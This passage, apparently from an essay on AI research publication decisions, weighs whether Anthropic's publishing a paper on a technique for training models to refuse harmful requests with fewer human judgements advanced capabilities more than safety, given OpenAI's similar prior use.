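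| The paper still has a safety benefit that prior use doesn't cancel. | Met. Followers could train models to refuse harmful requests without paying for as many human judgements. |

Prior use therefore gave Anthropic little reason to lower its estimate of how much the paper would advance capabilities. Publishing may still have been the right decision, because the method probably did more to make models safe and pleasant to use than to make them more capable. If Anthropic had waited until April 2023, it would have known that OpenAI was using a similar technique, but the safety benefit would have come four months later and followers would still have gained from the paper.
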